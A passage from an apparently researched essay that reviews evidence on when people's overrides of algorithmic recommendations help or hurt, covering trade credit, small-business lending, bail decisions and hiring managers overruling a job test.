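Almost all of the improvement from the suppliers' extra freedom came from customers that were private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. For companies listed on the stock market, and for private ones with social media accounts, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model already had enough information about these companies, some of it from unconventional sources.

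Suppliers often had information about the smallest and most obscure businesses that wasn't in the model. They took these customers' orders, spoke to them and sometimes kept notes. In one note, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days' credit from the start. Suppliers were more likely to have written a comment about the customers whose credit they changed most. That is consistent with their using private information, although it doesn't prove that the information was correct.

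The car lender's results seem to show the opposite. According to the published version of *Rise of the Machines*, people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance barely changed. This lender would have lost money by sending the hard cases to a person and leaving the easy ones to the algorithm, as a manager might expect to do.

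The two experiments are consistent because cases can be hard for different reasons. A file may contain many relevant facts that are difficult to combine, such as a low income, a large loan and an old bankruptcy, and an algorithm is good at weighing these together. Or the most important facts may be missing from the file, which gives an advantage to a person who knows them. The car lender got its applications through dealerships, so its underwriters probably had fewer chances to learn about a borrower than a supplier who dealt with the same customer every month.

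A lender could therefore set different limits for different customers. In the suppliers' case, overrides for listed companies had no measurable benefit, so a low limit would have done little harm. The same limit for obscure private businesses would have prevented the overrides that helped.

Officers sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than the risk of default. Suppliers with the slider also changed credit more for customers with many competing suppliers, and those customers then paid less reliably than similar customers of the other group. But orders grew 68 percent more among suppliers with the slider. The order figures cover each supplier as a whole, and many are customers' projections, so we can't tell from them whether the riskier credit brought in the extra orders. If it did, overrides that were wrong by the standard of a model trained to predict late payment may have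 been right for the supplier.

### Seeing the model's reasons

Officers can also improve on a recommendation by noticing that it makes little sense. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, but the size of the improvement differed across the four conditions.

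Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the algorithm was highly accurate, so accepting its advice was usually right. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected a mistake. Showing evaluators the reasons for the algorithm's advice hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but made their disagreements more accurate. A bank that tracked only the override rate would have concluded that showing the reasons had little effect.

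The most useful clue was what the researchers call self-contradiction, when the factors the algorithm highlighted didn't fit together. For instance, it might recommend refusing an applicant when most of the factors it listed were in their favour. Evaluators disagreed with it more often in these cases and were more likely to be right. Other differences in how evaluators and the algorithm judged applicants also led to disagreement, but didn't improve the decisions.

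The evaluators mostly helped by approving good borrowers whom the algorithm would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. But disagreeing with the algorithm very often made decisions worse. This is some of the most direct evidence from lending that an upper limit on overrides can be useful, though other banks can't copy a specific limit from it, because the right limit depends on how often the algorithm is wrong.

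Explanations alone may not be enough. *1 + 1 > 2?* describes another field experiment, at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information about borrowers or only the machine's explanations. With both, they significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone. The combination seems to have made them reconsider the case. They connected facts from the explanation with others they had overlooked. The gender gap in their decisions also shrank.

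Both experiments suggest that officers need a way to form their own view of an applicant. Officers can't easily check an explanation without the underlying facts, or use a long file without knowing which parts the machine relied on. Neither experiment shows that it helps to have officers write down a decision before they see the recommendation, a separate method that researchers have tried with AI assistants.

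Loan officers may also avoid seeing the reasons for an AI's predictions. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans from an American lender. When explanations showed that the AI marked down women or people who weren't white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were described as purely financial or left out demographic details. Participants seem to have preferred not to know that their bonus depended on discrimination.

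Fair lending law forbids a bank to mark applicants down for their race or sex, so an officer who notices this in a score has a good reason to override it, even though many such overrides would count as mistakes if judged only by profit. The bank should also find out what caused the problem, because otherwise it will affect applicants whose officers don't check for it.

### A lender that usually overruled its AI's refusals

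The limits that American bankers discussed in the 1990s would have been useless at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of the lender's officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of them.

People made all the company's lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because it wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses and regulators had capped its interest rate at 24 percent, which made it harder to charge risky borrowers more. The AI, which uses over 20,000 variables, now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

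Officers were much more generous than the AI. The average loan they approved was larger, cheaper and longer:

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |

The researchers estimated that the officers' decisions earned 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. The difference on each loan averaged only 0.2 percent of the amount lent and varied widely. Officers reduced the profit on about 43 percent of loans.

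The officers may not have added anything on average. The company never tried the AI's terms on these borrowers, so the researchers had to estimate what those terms would have earned. For applicants the AI would have refused, they assumed the company would lend the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. This lowered the AI's average rate from 18.15 to 16.39 percent. That drop is large compared with the officers' average gain of 0.2 percent, so a different assumption could turn the gain into a loss.

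They also assumed that each borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms. Liu (2026), in a conference discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, calls this the most troubling assumption. Suppose that the AI recommends 100,000 yuan, an officer lends 160,000 and the borrower defaults. Under this assumption, the borrower would also have defaulted on the smaller loan, so the calculation leaves out the harm the officer did by lending too much and will tend to make bigger loans look better than they are.

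Chen and colleagues repeated their main tests on loans with a low likelihood of default and got similar results. Very few borrowers failed to repay the principal anyway, partly because of how the company collects its debts, which can include pressuring borrowers through their relatives and business contacts. China also has no personal bankruptcy, so the same generous lending could lose money in a country where borrowers can have their debts cancelled.

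The 61 percent figure is the low-side loans as a share of all approved loans, so it isn't the low-side override rate either. That rate is their share of all the applications that the AI recommended refusing. The number of those applications is unknown, because privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about applicants it rejects. About 11,300 loans in the sample went against the AI. Officers therefore overrode 75 percent of the recommended refusals if there were 15,000 of them, but 9 percent if there were 120,000, in which case the lender would comply with a 10 percent limit.

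The data include no high-side overrides, in which an officer rejects an applicant the AI approved. The company told the researchers that these are rare. Liu suggests that the company could at least report what share of AI-approved applicants officers reject. If the share were below 5 percent, the missing data would matter little, but at 20 to 30 percent the findings would need stronger caveats. The share still wouldn't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

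### Why some officers' changes were worth more

Chen and colleagues care more about the differences between loans than about the average. They used officers' written notes and other records to find out when officers added most to the estimated profit. The table converts their results into percentage points of the amount lent. Each row compares loans where a particular circumstance was present with other loans.

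| Circumstance | Share of loans | Change in officers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.4 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.2 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.0 |
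| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −0.7 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.5 |
| Officer asked for information the AI had already used | 17.6% | −0.5 |
| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.4 |

The first four rows involve what lenders call soft information, which is hard to put into a database. One officer noted that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another explained that a rise in debt had paid for a home renovation that was now finished. The AI's data included the debt but might not have included the reason for it.

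An earlier study of lending to small businesses, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, helps explain how officers find such facts. A machine learning model was much better than officers at using the figures in the file. The officers concentrated on a few striking figures, such as a sudden jump in cash flow. But they used these as red flags to decide what to ask the borrower, and so gathered information the model lacked.

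These positive effects may be too large. The sample contains only approved loans, and Liu expects this to exaggerate the value of soft information. An officer who hears about a supportive family is more likely to approve the loan, but the sample leaves out applicants with supportive-sounding families whom the officer refused for another reason.

The evidence that hometown ties did harm is more convincing, because the company assigns applications at random and officers couldn't choose borrowers from their own area. Coming from the same place might have helped an officer learn more about the borrower, but any benefit was smaller than the harm from leniency. The company also deliberately created some of the pressure to approve loans by showing each officer's progress in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who fell behind made less profitable changes.

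Chen and colleagues interpret the results for borrowers with other loans, and for officers who asked for information the AI had already used, as signs of algorithm aversion, but the evidence is indirect. An officer may ask to see a business permit because something in the interview sounded wrong. Borrowers with several loans have complicated finances, and the American car underwriters also handled complicated finances badly, even though they had no algorithm to reject.

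Incentives also seem to have affected the car underwriters, whose company competes with other lenders for each loan. To lend a risky borrower more than 125 percent of the car's value, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. Just below that limit, they could offer a competitive rate and win the loan. Underwriters made an unusual number of loans just below the limit, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates. After three years, the algorithm's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. Counting exceptions would not have revealed the problem, because loans below the limit didn't need one.

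In July 2024 the Chinese lender tried to improve its officers' incentives by giving the default rate on their recent loans the same weight as the number of loans they approved. After that, hometown ties no longer had a statistically significant effect, and notes about family support and business prospects became more valuable. But being behind colleagues did more harm than before, and so did the behaviour that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion. Officers with more at stake may have trusted their own judgement more, including when it was worse than the AI's. The new rules may not explain all of these changes, because at about the same time the company separated the officers from the department that finds new borrowers.

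## Bail: most judges' overrides did worse than the algorithm

Bail offers unusually good evidence on whether overrides are correct. Courts can't see what people jailed before trial would have done if released, just as banks can't see whether applicants they refused would have repaid. But economists have found a way to deal with this problem in bail cases.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge can release the defendant until the case is over, either on a promise to return or with conditions such as regular check-ins. The judge can also detain them or set money bail, which keeps them in jail unless they pay. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who faced drug, gun and traffic charges in 2018. He couldn't pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty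 while they are there.

Bail is meant to ensure that defendants return to court and don't commit crimes in the meantime. Researchers call a failure on either count pretrial misconduct, and many courts give judges a score that predicts it. The form Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013 gave a defendant seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, two for having missed court before, two for earlier misdemeanour convictions and two for a history of drug or alcohol abuse. Someone with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range, and one more point, for example for a past felony conviction, made them high risk.

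The score is only a prediction. It becomes a recommendation once someone decides which scores should lead to release. A judge makes an upward override by detaining a person the tool recommends releasing, and a downward override by releasing a person it recommends detaining.

### Why nobody can simply count the mistakes

Misconduct is only visible among people who are free to commit it. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. An algorithm would also have released 800, but not all the same people:

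| Judge | Algorithm | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | Would release | 700 | 90 |
| Releases | Would detain | 100 | 30 |
| Detains | Would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Detains | Would detain | 100 | Unknown |

Of the 800 people the judge released, 120 committed misconduct, a rate of 15 percent. The algorithm's rate depends on how many of the 100 people it would have released but the judge detained would have committed misconduct. If 10 would have, the algorithm's rate is 12.5 percent and the judge's overrides did harm. If 50 would have, its rate is 17.5 percent and the overrides helped.

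The judge may have detained those 100 people because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat against a witness. They would then be riskier than released defendants with the same scores, so assuming that the two groups would have behaved alike would make the algorithm look better than it is.

### Using lenient judges to fill the gap

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, solved this problem for a large city in the mid-Atlantic region. The 2025 journal version has the same main results. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for people with the highest new-arrest score, about 16 percent of cases, and some form of release for everyone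 else.

Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The overall rate was 18 percent, just above the upper limit the prison guide suggests. Because the tool recommended release so often, upward overrides were slightly more common than downward ones, at roughly 10 and 8 per 100 cases. Some upward overrides may have been unintentional, because the researchers counted defendants who couldn't pay their bail as detained, even if the judge had expected them to pay.

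The solution depends on how the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, whether someone faced a strict or a lenient judge was close to random. The strictest judges released just over 70 percent of defendants and the most lenient more than 95 percent, so very few outcomes are missing for the lenient judges.

Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. From this they estimated that 14.7 percent of defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. They repeated this using only defendants with scores below a certain cutoff. For the people the tool recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 percent. By trying many cutoffs, they worked out what the algorithm's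 misconduct rate would have been at any release rate the judges chose.

In the example above, this method would estimate the misconduct rate for the 800 people with the lowest scores as a group. If that rate were 13 percent, the algorithm's choices would have led to 104 cases of misconduct, compared with 120 under the judge's choices.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates skill from leniency. Suppose a judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but thinks the court should release people with somewhat higher scores. That judge will override many recommendations to detain, and a larger share of the people released will commit misconduct. But the algorithm would have had the same misconduct rate if it had released that many people, so the judge's overrides reflect a more lenient policy, not worse predictions.

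### Ninety percent did worse

After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that released defendants had a higher misconduct rate under 90 percent of the judges than they would have had under the algorithm at the same release rate, and a lower one under the other 10 percent. On average, the rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. Letting the algorithm choose whom to release, without changing how many, would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

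The method's main weakness is that it extends a line beyond most of the data. The researchers tried a more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour from the people whom that judge detained. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The algorithm was fairly simple, adding up points for things like age and past arrests. When the researchers compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine learning model, the share who did worse rose to 95 percent.

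They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. A judge can do worse than chance by detaining people who are safer than the ones they release. Of the people these judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent for all defendants. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the people who stayed in jail would have committed misconduct.

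This result is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The standard error on the 69 percent is 14 points. If the true rate for all defendants were 16 percent, which is easily consistent with the data, the people in jail would have been about as risky as the people released.

Angelova and colleagues point out that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have. Despite the lower rate, the city would have had 15 more people committing misconduct, with 170 fewer in jail.

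### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past job as a prosecutor didn't predict who would do well, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

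Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into earlier and later halves, the judges who did well in the first half tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

To find out where the differences came from, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group of judges using only the facts the tool had. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they made good use of information the tool lacked. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their usual habits to the tool's facts and ignoring whatever else they noticed.

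*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, describes an earlier study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a model that copied judges' decisions also did better than the judges. Those judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They were most likely to release a high-risk person if the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

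In the mid-Atlantic city, the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other, unrelated defendants over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rates didn't change. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for defendants who weren't white and close to zero for white defendants. Misconduct rates among the people released barely changed.

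Judges in the weaker group set money bail more often, and did especially badly when they set it. The tool's report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge who set bail without asking was guessing who could pay. The better judges relied more on drug and alcohol conditions, supervision and orders to stay away from victims. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and money, and less on race.

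If release conditions such as supervision or treatment prevent misconduct, some of the better judges' success came from those conditions rather than from choosing the right people to release. An override with good conditions could then be worthwhile even if the judge predicted misconduct no better than the tool did.

The setting may also have limited how well judges could do. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted under five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. The Chinese loan officers had half an hour with each borrower but still reduced the profit on many loans.

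### Did the judges have other aims?

A judge may care about more than the one thing a score measures, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the omitted payoff problem. For example, a judge might release a single parent despite a fairly high risk because detention would put the children into care. A study of misconduct could count that decision as a mistake. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) also gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let judges override a rule, and adds that people may see individual human judgement as more legitimate.

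Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in this city let bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. The court told them explicitly not to pursue other aims. The researchers also checked several aims that judges might have had anyway:

| Possible aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Preventing serious crime more than missed court dates | 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm when the researchers weighted misconduct by its cost to society |
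| Reducing racial disparities | About a third of judges had smaller disparities than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges tended to be the fairer ones |
| Favouring certain kinds of defendant | At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group by race, age, education or seriousness of charge |

This is a good answer to the claim that the judges were doing their legal job well, but a weaker account of their motives. None of the groups in the last row is made up of parents or people with jobs, and the researchers accept that a judge with a forbidden aim may have predicted misconduct well. But it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would make a judge stricter for a few shifts after a stranger's arrest.

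The reply wouldn't work for sentencing, where judges may lawfully consider punishment and deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of a sentencing tool in Virginia. The defendant's age, marital status and employment were each linked to judges being more lenient than the tool advised. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than its advice implied. A court could defend leniency towards someone who would lose a job, but not the racial gap, and an override rate would count both.

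### When judges follow the advice more often

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues compared judges who usually followed recommendations to release defendants with judges who usually didn't. About 15 percent of judges followed fewer than 40 percent of these recommendations, while 22 percent followed more than 70 percent. The judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as the stricter judges, yet the defendants assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend.

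The stricter judges' defendants did not reoffend less, as they should have if those judges had been good at spotting dangerous people whom the tool missed. Their upward overrides seem to have put more people in jail without making anyone safer. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more. A judge's area, previous job and age helped to predict how often they followed the recommendations. But half of the variation between judges remained unexplained by anything the researchers could observe, so a court could have made only a rough prediction from a judge's background.

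Upward overrides can be far more common than in the mid-Atlantic city. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), New York City's tool recommended release without conditions for 79 percent of people charged with a violent felony between 2021 and 2023. Judges granted it to 25 percent. They therefore overrode more than two-thirds of these recommendations, even if the tool had recommended release without conditions for everyone who received it. For misdemeanours, the tool recommended release without conditions for 92 percent and judges granted it to 78 percent.

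One reason judges are so strict is that selective labels affect them as well as researchers. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found evidence that a recommendation can change this calculation. Kentucky's judges could already see whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In the months before June 2011, about 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 percent of those defendants without money bail. Then a new law recommended no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for people at high risk, so Albright could use them as a comparison.

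Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, although their scores meant the same as before. The law also required judges to consider the scores, which could explain part of the rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used them in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright found that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for cases just below the high-risk cutoff.

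As a further check, Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. A score could hardly have given a judge any new information about them, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if a release goes wrong, some of the blame falls on whoever wrote the recommendation rather than on the judge.

A low override rate may mean that judges trust the tool's predictions, or that they feel safer when they can point to its advice. Elections can also lower the rate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so the drop in overrides didn't mean the judges were using the tool any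 better.

### A trial where the tool did worse than the judge

Evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way. Judicial officers there chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets people go without paying. In a randomised trial from 2017 to 2019, they saw recommendations from a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in half of the cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40 percent of its cases.

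Random assignment gets around selective labels in a different way. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that number is 700 in each half. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of them with the tool and 580 without it, the tool has prevented 20 unnecessary cash bails. The researchers can observe the 600 and the 580, so they can calculate the difference without knowing the 700.

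The judge went against the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points, but made no significant difference to how many mistakes the judge made.

The tool never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. But they found it would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, and it didn't clearly make up for this by catching more people who went on to commit crimes. The judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the data didn't show which was better. The researchers also gave the same information to Llama 3, an open language model since overtaken by much stronger ones, and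 it was too harsh as well.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the whole trial. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the tool cut the use of signature bonds from 58 to 45 percent. But 28 percent of all defendants in the group with the tool committed new crimes, compared with 27 percent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't change significantly either.

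Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The tool was bad at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail itself also seemed to have little effect, as they estimate that it would change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. Where that is true, even a perfect override will rarely change what a defendant does.

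The first of these reasons also helps explain why the judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse. That city had developed its tool using its own defendants and updated it several times. The two studies also tested different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so it couldn't do worse by being too harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations unchanged, and it did worse than the judge mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. A tool could rank defendants well and still fail this second test if its cutoff was in the wrong place.

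Judges in Dane County would therefore have had good reason to override many of the tool's recommendations for cash bail. An upper limit on overrides would have pushed them towards the tool's harsher policy, so moving the cutoff would have been better.

### One rate for a whole court

In the mid-Atlantic city, the better and weaker judges had similar override rates, so upper and lower limits on those rates could not have distinguished them. At the same release rate, the weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, while the better group's was 1.5 points below it.

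Suppose a court has ten judges who each release 500 people. With those gaps, each weaker judge's choices lead to about 17.5 more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's would, and each better judge's lead to about 7.5 fewer. The table shows the effect of letting the algorithm choose whom to release while keeping each judge's release rate.

| The algorithm replaces | 8 weaker and 2 better judges | 5 weaker and 5 better judges |
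|---|---|---|
| Every judge's choices | 125 fewer cases | 50 fewer cases |
| Only the weaker judges' choices | 140 fewer cases | 87.5 fewer cases |

In the first court, applying a single rule to every judge loses little of the possible benefit, because there are so few good judges to restrict. In the second, it loses more than two-fifths. The loss therefore depends on the mix of judges, which the court can't learn from the override rate.

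A cap on overrides would probably do less good than the table suggests, because judges would still choose which overrides to keep. A weaker judge might keep overrides based on a missing phone number and drop those based on a real threat. A better judge would have to give up some overrides that were preventing crimes or keeping harmless people out of jail.

To encourage overrides by the better judges and curb them among the weaker ones, a court would first have to know who they are. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues found most individual estimates too imprecise to rely on. They could say with some confidence what share of judges did worse than the algorithm, but usually not whether a particular judge did. This is a serious obstacle to setting limits for individual reviewers.

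A court could make some improvements without ranking its judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the facts that the better judges use. A court could also tell judges to ask what a defendant can afford before setting money bail. It could regularly show judges what happened to the people they released, although that feedback would leave out the people they detained.

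## Hiring: managers who overruled a job test made worse hires

Employers face the same selective labels problem as bail courts, because they never see how the applicants they rejected would have worked out. But a large employer often has many managers hiring for the same job, so it can compare their hires.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, made this comparison at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs. The exact job is confidential, but it resembled data entry, call handling or marking standardised tests, and each worker did one main task alone. The firms worried most about turnover. Workers who had left stayed a median of 99 days, including several weeks of paid training at the start.

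A testing company sold the firms an online questionnaire about applicants' computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. The company had compared applicants' answers with their later performance to find the questions that best predicted success. Its algorithm graded 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow (moderate) and 20 percent red (lowest). Hiring managers saw each applicant's colour and also had their own impressions from CVs and interviews. The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred.

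The firms introduced the test one location at a time, so Hoffman and colleagues could check whether hires began to stay longer when a location adopted it, compared with hires made in the same months at locations without it. In data on nearly 266,000 hires, the test lengthened stays by just over 25 percent and raised the share of hires who lasted a year by 7.5 percentage points, even though managers were free to ignore its recommendations.

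### Counting exceptions

The study calls an override an exception. A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. A pool is everyone that one manager was considering for jobs at one location in a given month. The exception rate for a pool is

(yellow hires × unhired greens + red hires × unhired greens and yellows) ÷ the largest total possible in that pool

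Suppose a manager has three jobs to fill and a pool of five greens, three yellows and two reds. The largest total comes from hiring both reds and one yellow. Each red is hired ahead of five greens and two yellows, and the yellow is hired ahead of five greens, so the total is 2 × 7 + 5 = 19. Here are some of the manager's options:

| Hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 greens | 0 | 0% |
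| 2 greens, 1 yellow | 1 × 3 = 3 | 16% |
| 2 greens, 1 red | 1 × 6 = 6 | 32% |
| 3 yellows | 3 × 5 = 15 | 79% |
| 1 yellow, 2 reds | 5 + 14 = 19 | 100% |

In the second and third rows, one hire in three goes against the test. The red hire counts twice as much because it passes over six people with better scores instead of three. Dividing by 19 adjusts for the pool, so that managers with few greens to choose from don't seem to overrule the test more than they do.

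The average exception rate in the study was 22 percent. This rate can't be compared with the 5 to 15 percent band for prisons because it isn't the share of hires that went against the test. In a pool with the study's average mix of colours, where managers hire 19 percent of applicants, ignoring the test and hiring at random would give a rate of about 32 percent, rather than 100 percent. An average of 22 percent therefore means that managers followed the test only loosely.

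### Better information or worse judgement

A manager might hire a yellow applicant because the interview revealed a strength that the questionnaire missed, because the manager likes the applicant for reasons that don't matter to the firm, or because the manager is too confident about judging people. The firm can't tell which from the exception alone.

Hoffman and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing managers at the same location who chose from similar pools. Suppose that greens at one location stay 120 days on average, and that one manager hires 100 greens while another hires 60 greens and 40 yellows. If the second manager makes exceptions only for yellows who are better than the available greens, those 40 should stay longer than 120 days on average, and the manager's overall average should be higher than the first manager's. If the overall average is only 114 days, the 40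 yellows must have averaged 105, and the manager would have done better to hire greens.

In the study, managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they were well informed. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, that manager's hires stayed about 6 percent less time, after adjusting for location, local unemployment, and the number of applicants and their colour ratings. A firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers roughly 15 percent longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

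Locations with many exceptions also gained less from adopting the test. It lengthened hires' stays by about 25 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

These managers may still have had some useful private information, since the results imply only that their bad exceptions outweighed their good ones. "Bias" in this study means any preference that the firm doesn't share, such as favoring applicants who have the same hobbies as the manager, so the results aren't evidence of racial or sex discrimination.

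The greens in a particular pool might have been unusually weak, which would justify hiring a yellow. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4 percent longer than that yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Among applicants who had lost out to a red, greens stayed 14 percent longer than that red and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Researchers can rarely observe how rejected applicants do in a job, but this comparison covers only those who were still available and whom the firm eventually hired.

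The firms' records also left out job offers. If every green applicant refused an offer and the manager then hired a yellow, the data would show an exception the manager never chose to make. The results held up in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this was less likely.

The harder problem is that nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Managers who make many may also be worse at other parts of hiring, such as choosing among applicants rated green or describing the job honestly. If so, making them follow the colour ratings would close only part of the gap between their hires and other managers' hires.

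Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire. A manager might reasonably choose someone who will leave sooner but work faster. The researchers had data on output per hour for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms, and managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people. The data rule out more than a tiny benefit. They don't cover the quality of the work, and Hoffman and colleagues caution that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork. These managers usually didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

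### When the recommender is biased

Following the test more closely would probably have helped these firms because its advice was good. But some hiring tools discriminate. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026) describes the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use, and reports that most American employers who screen with AI rely on the same few vendors. If one of these tools wrongly rejects an applicant, many employers may therefore reject that person.

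In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would correct such a tool. They asked 528 Americans to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Each participant saw five CVs at a time and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all about equally qualified. The fifth was a plainly unsuitable decoy. Anyone who avoided the decoy therefore had to pick two men from one group and one from the other.

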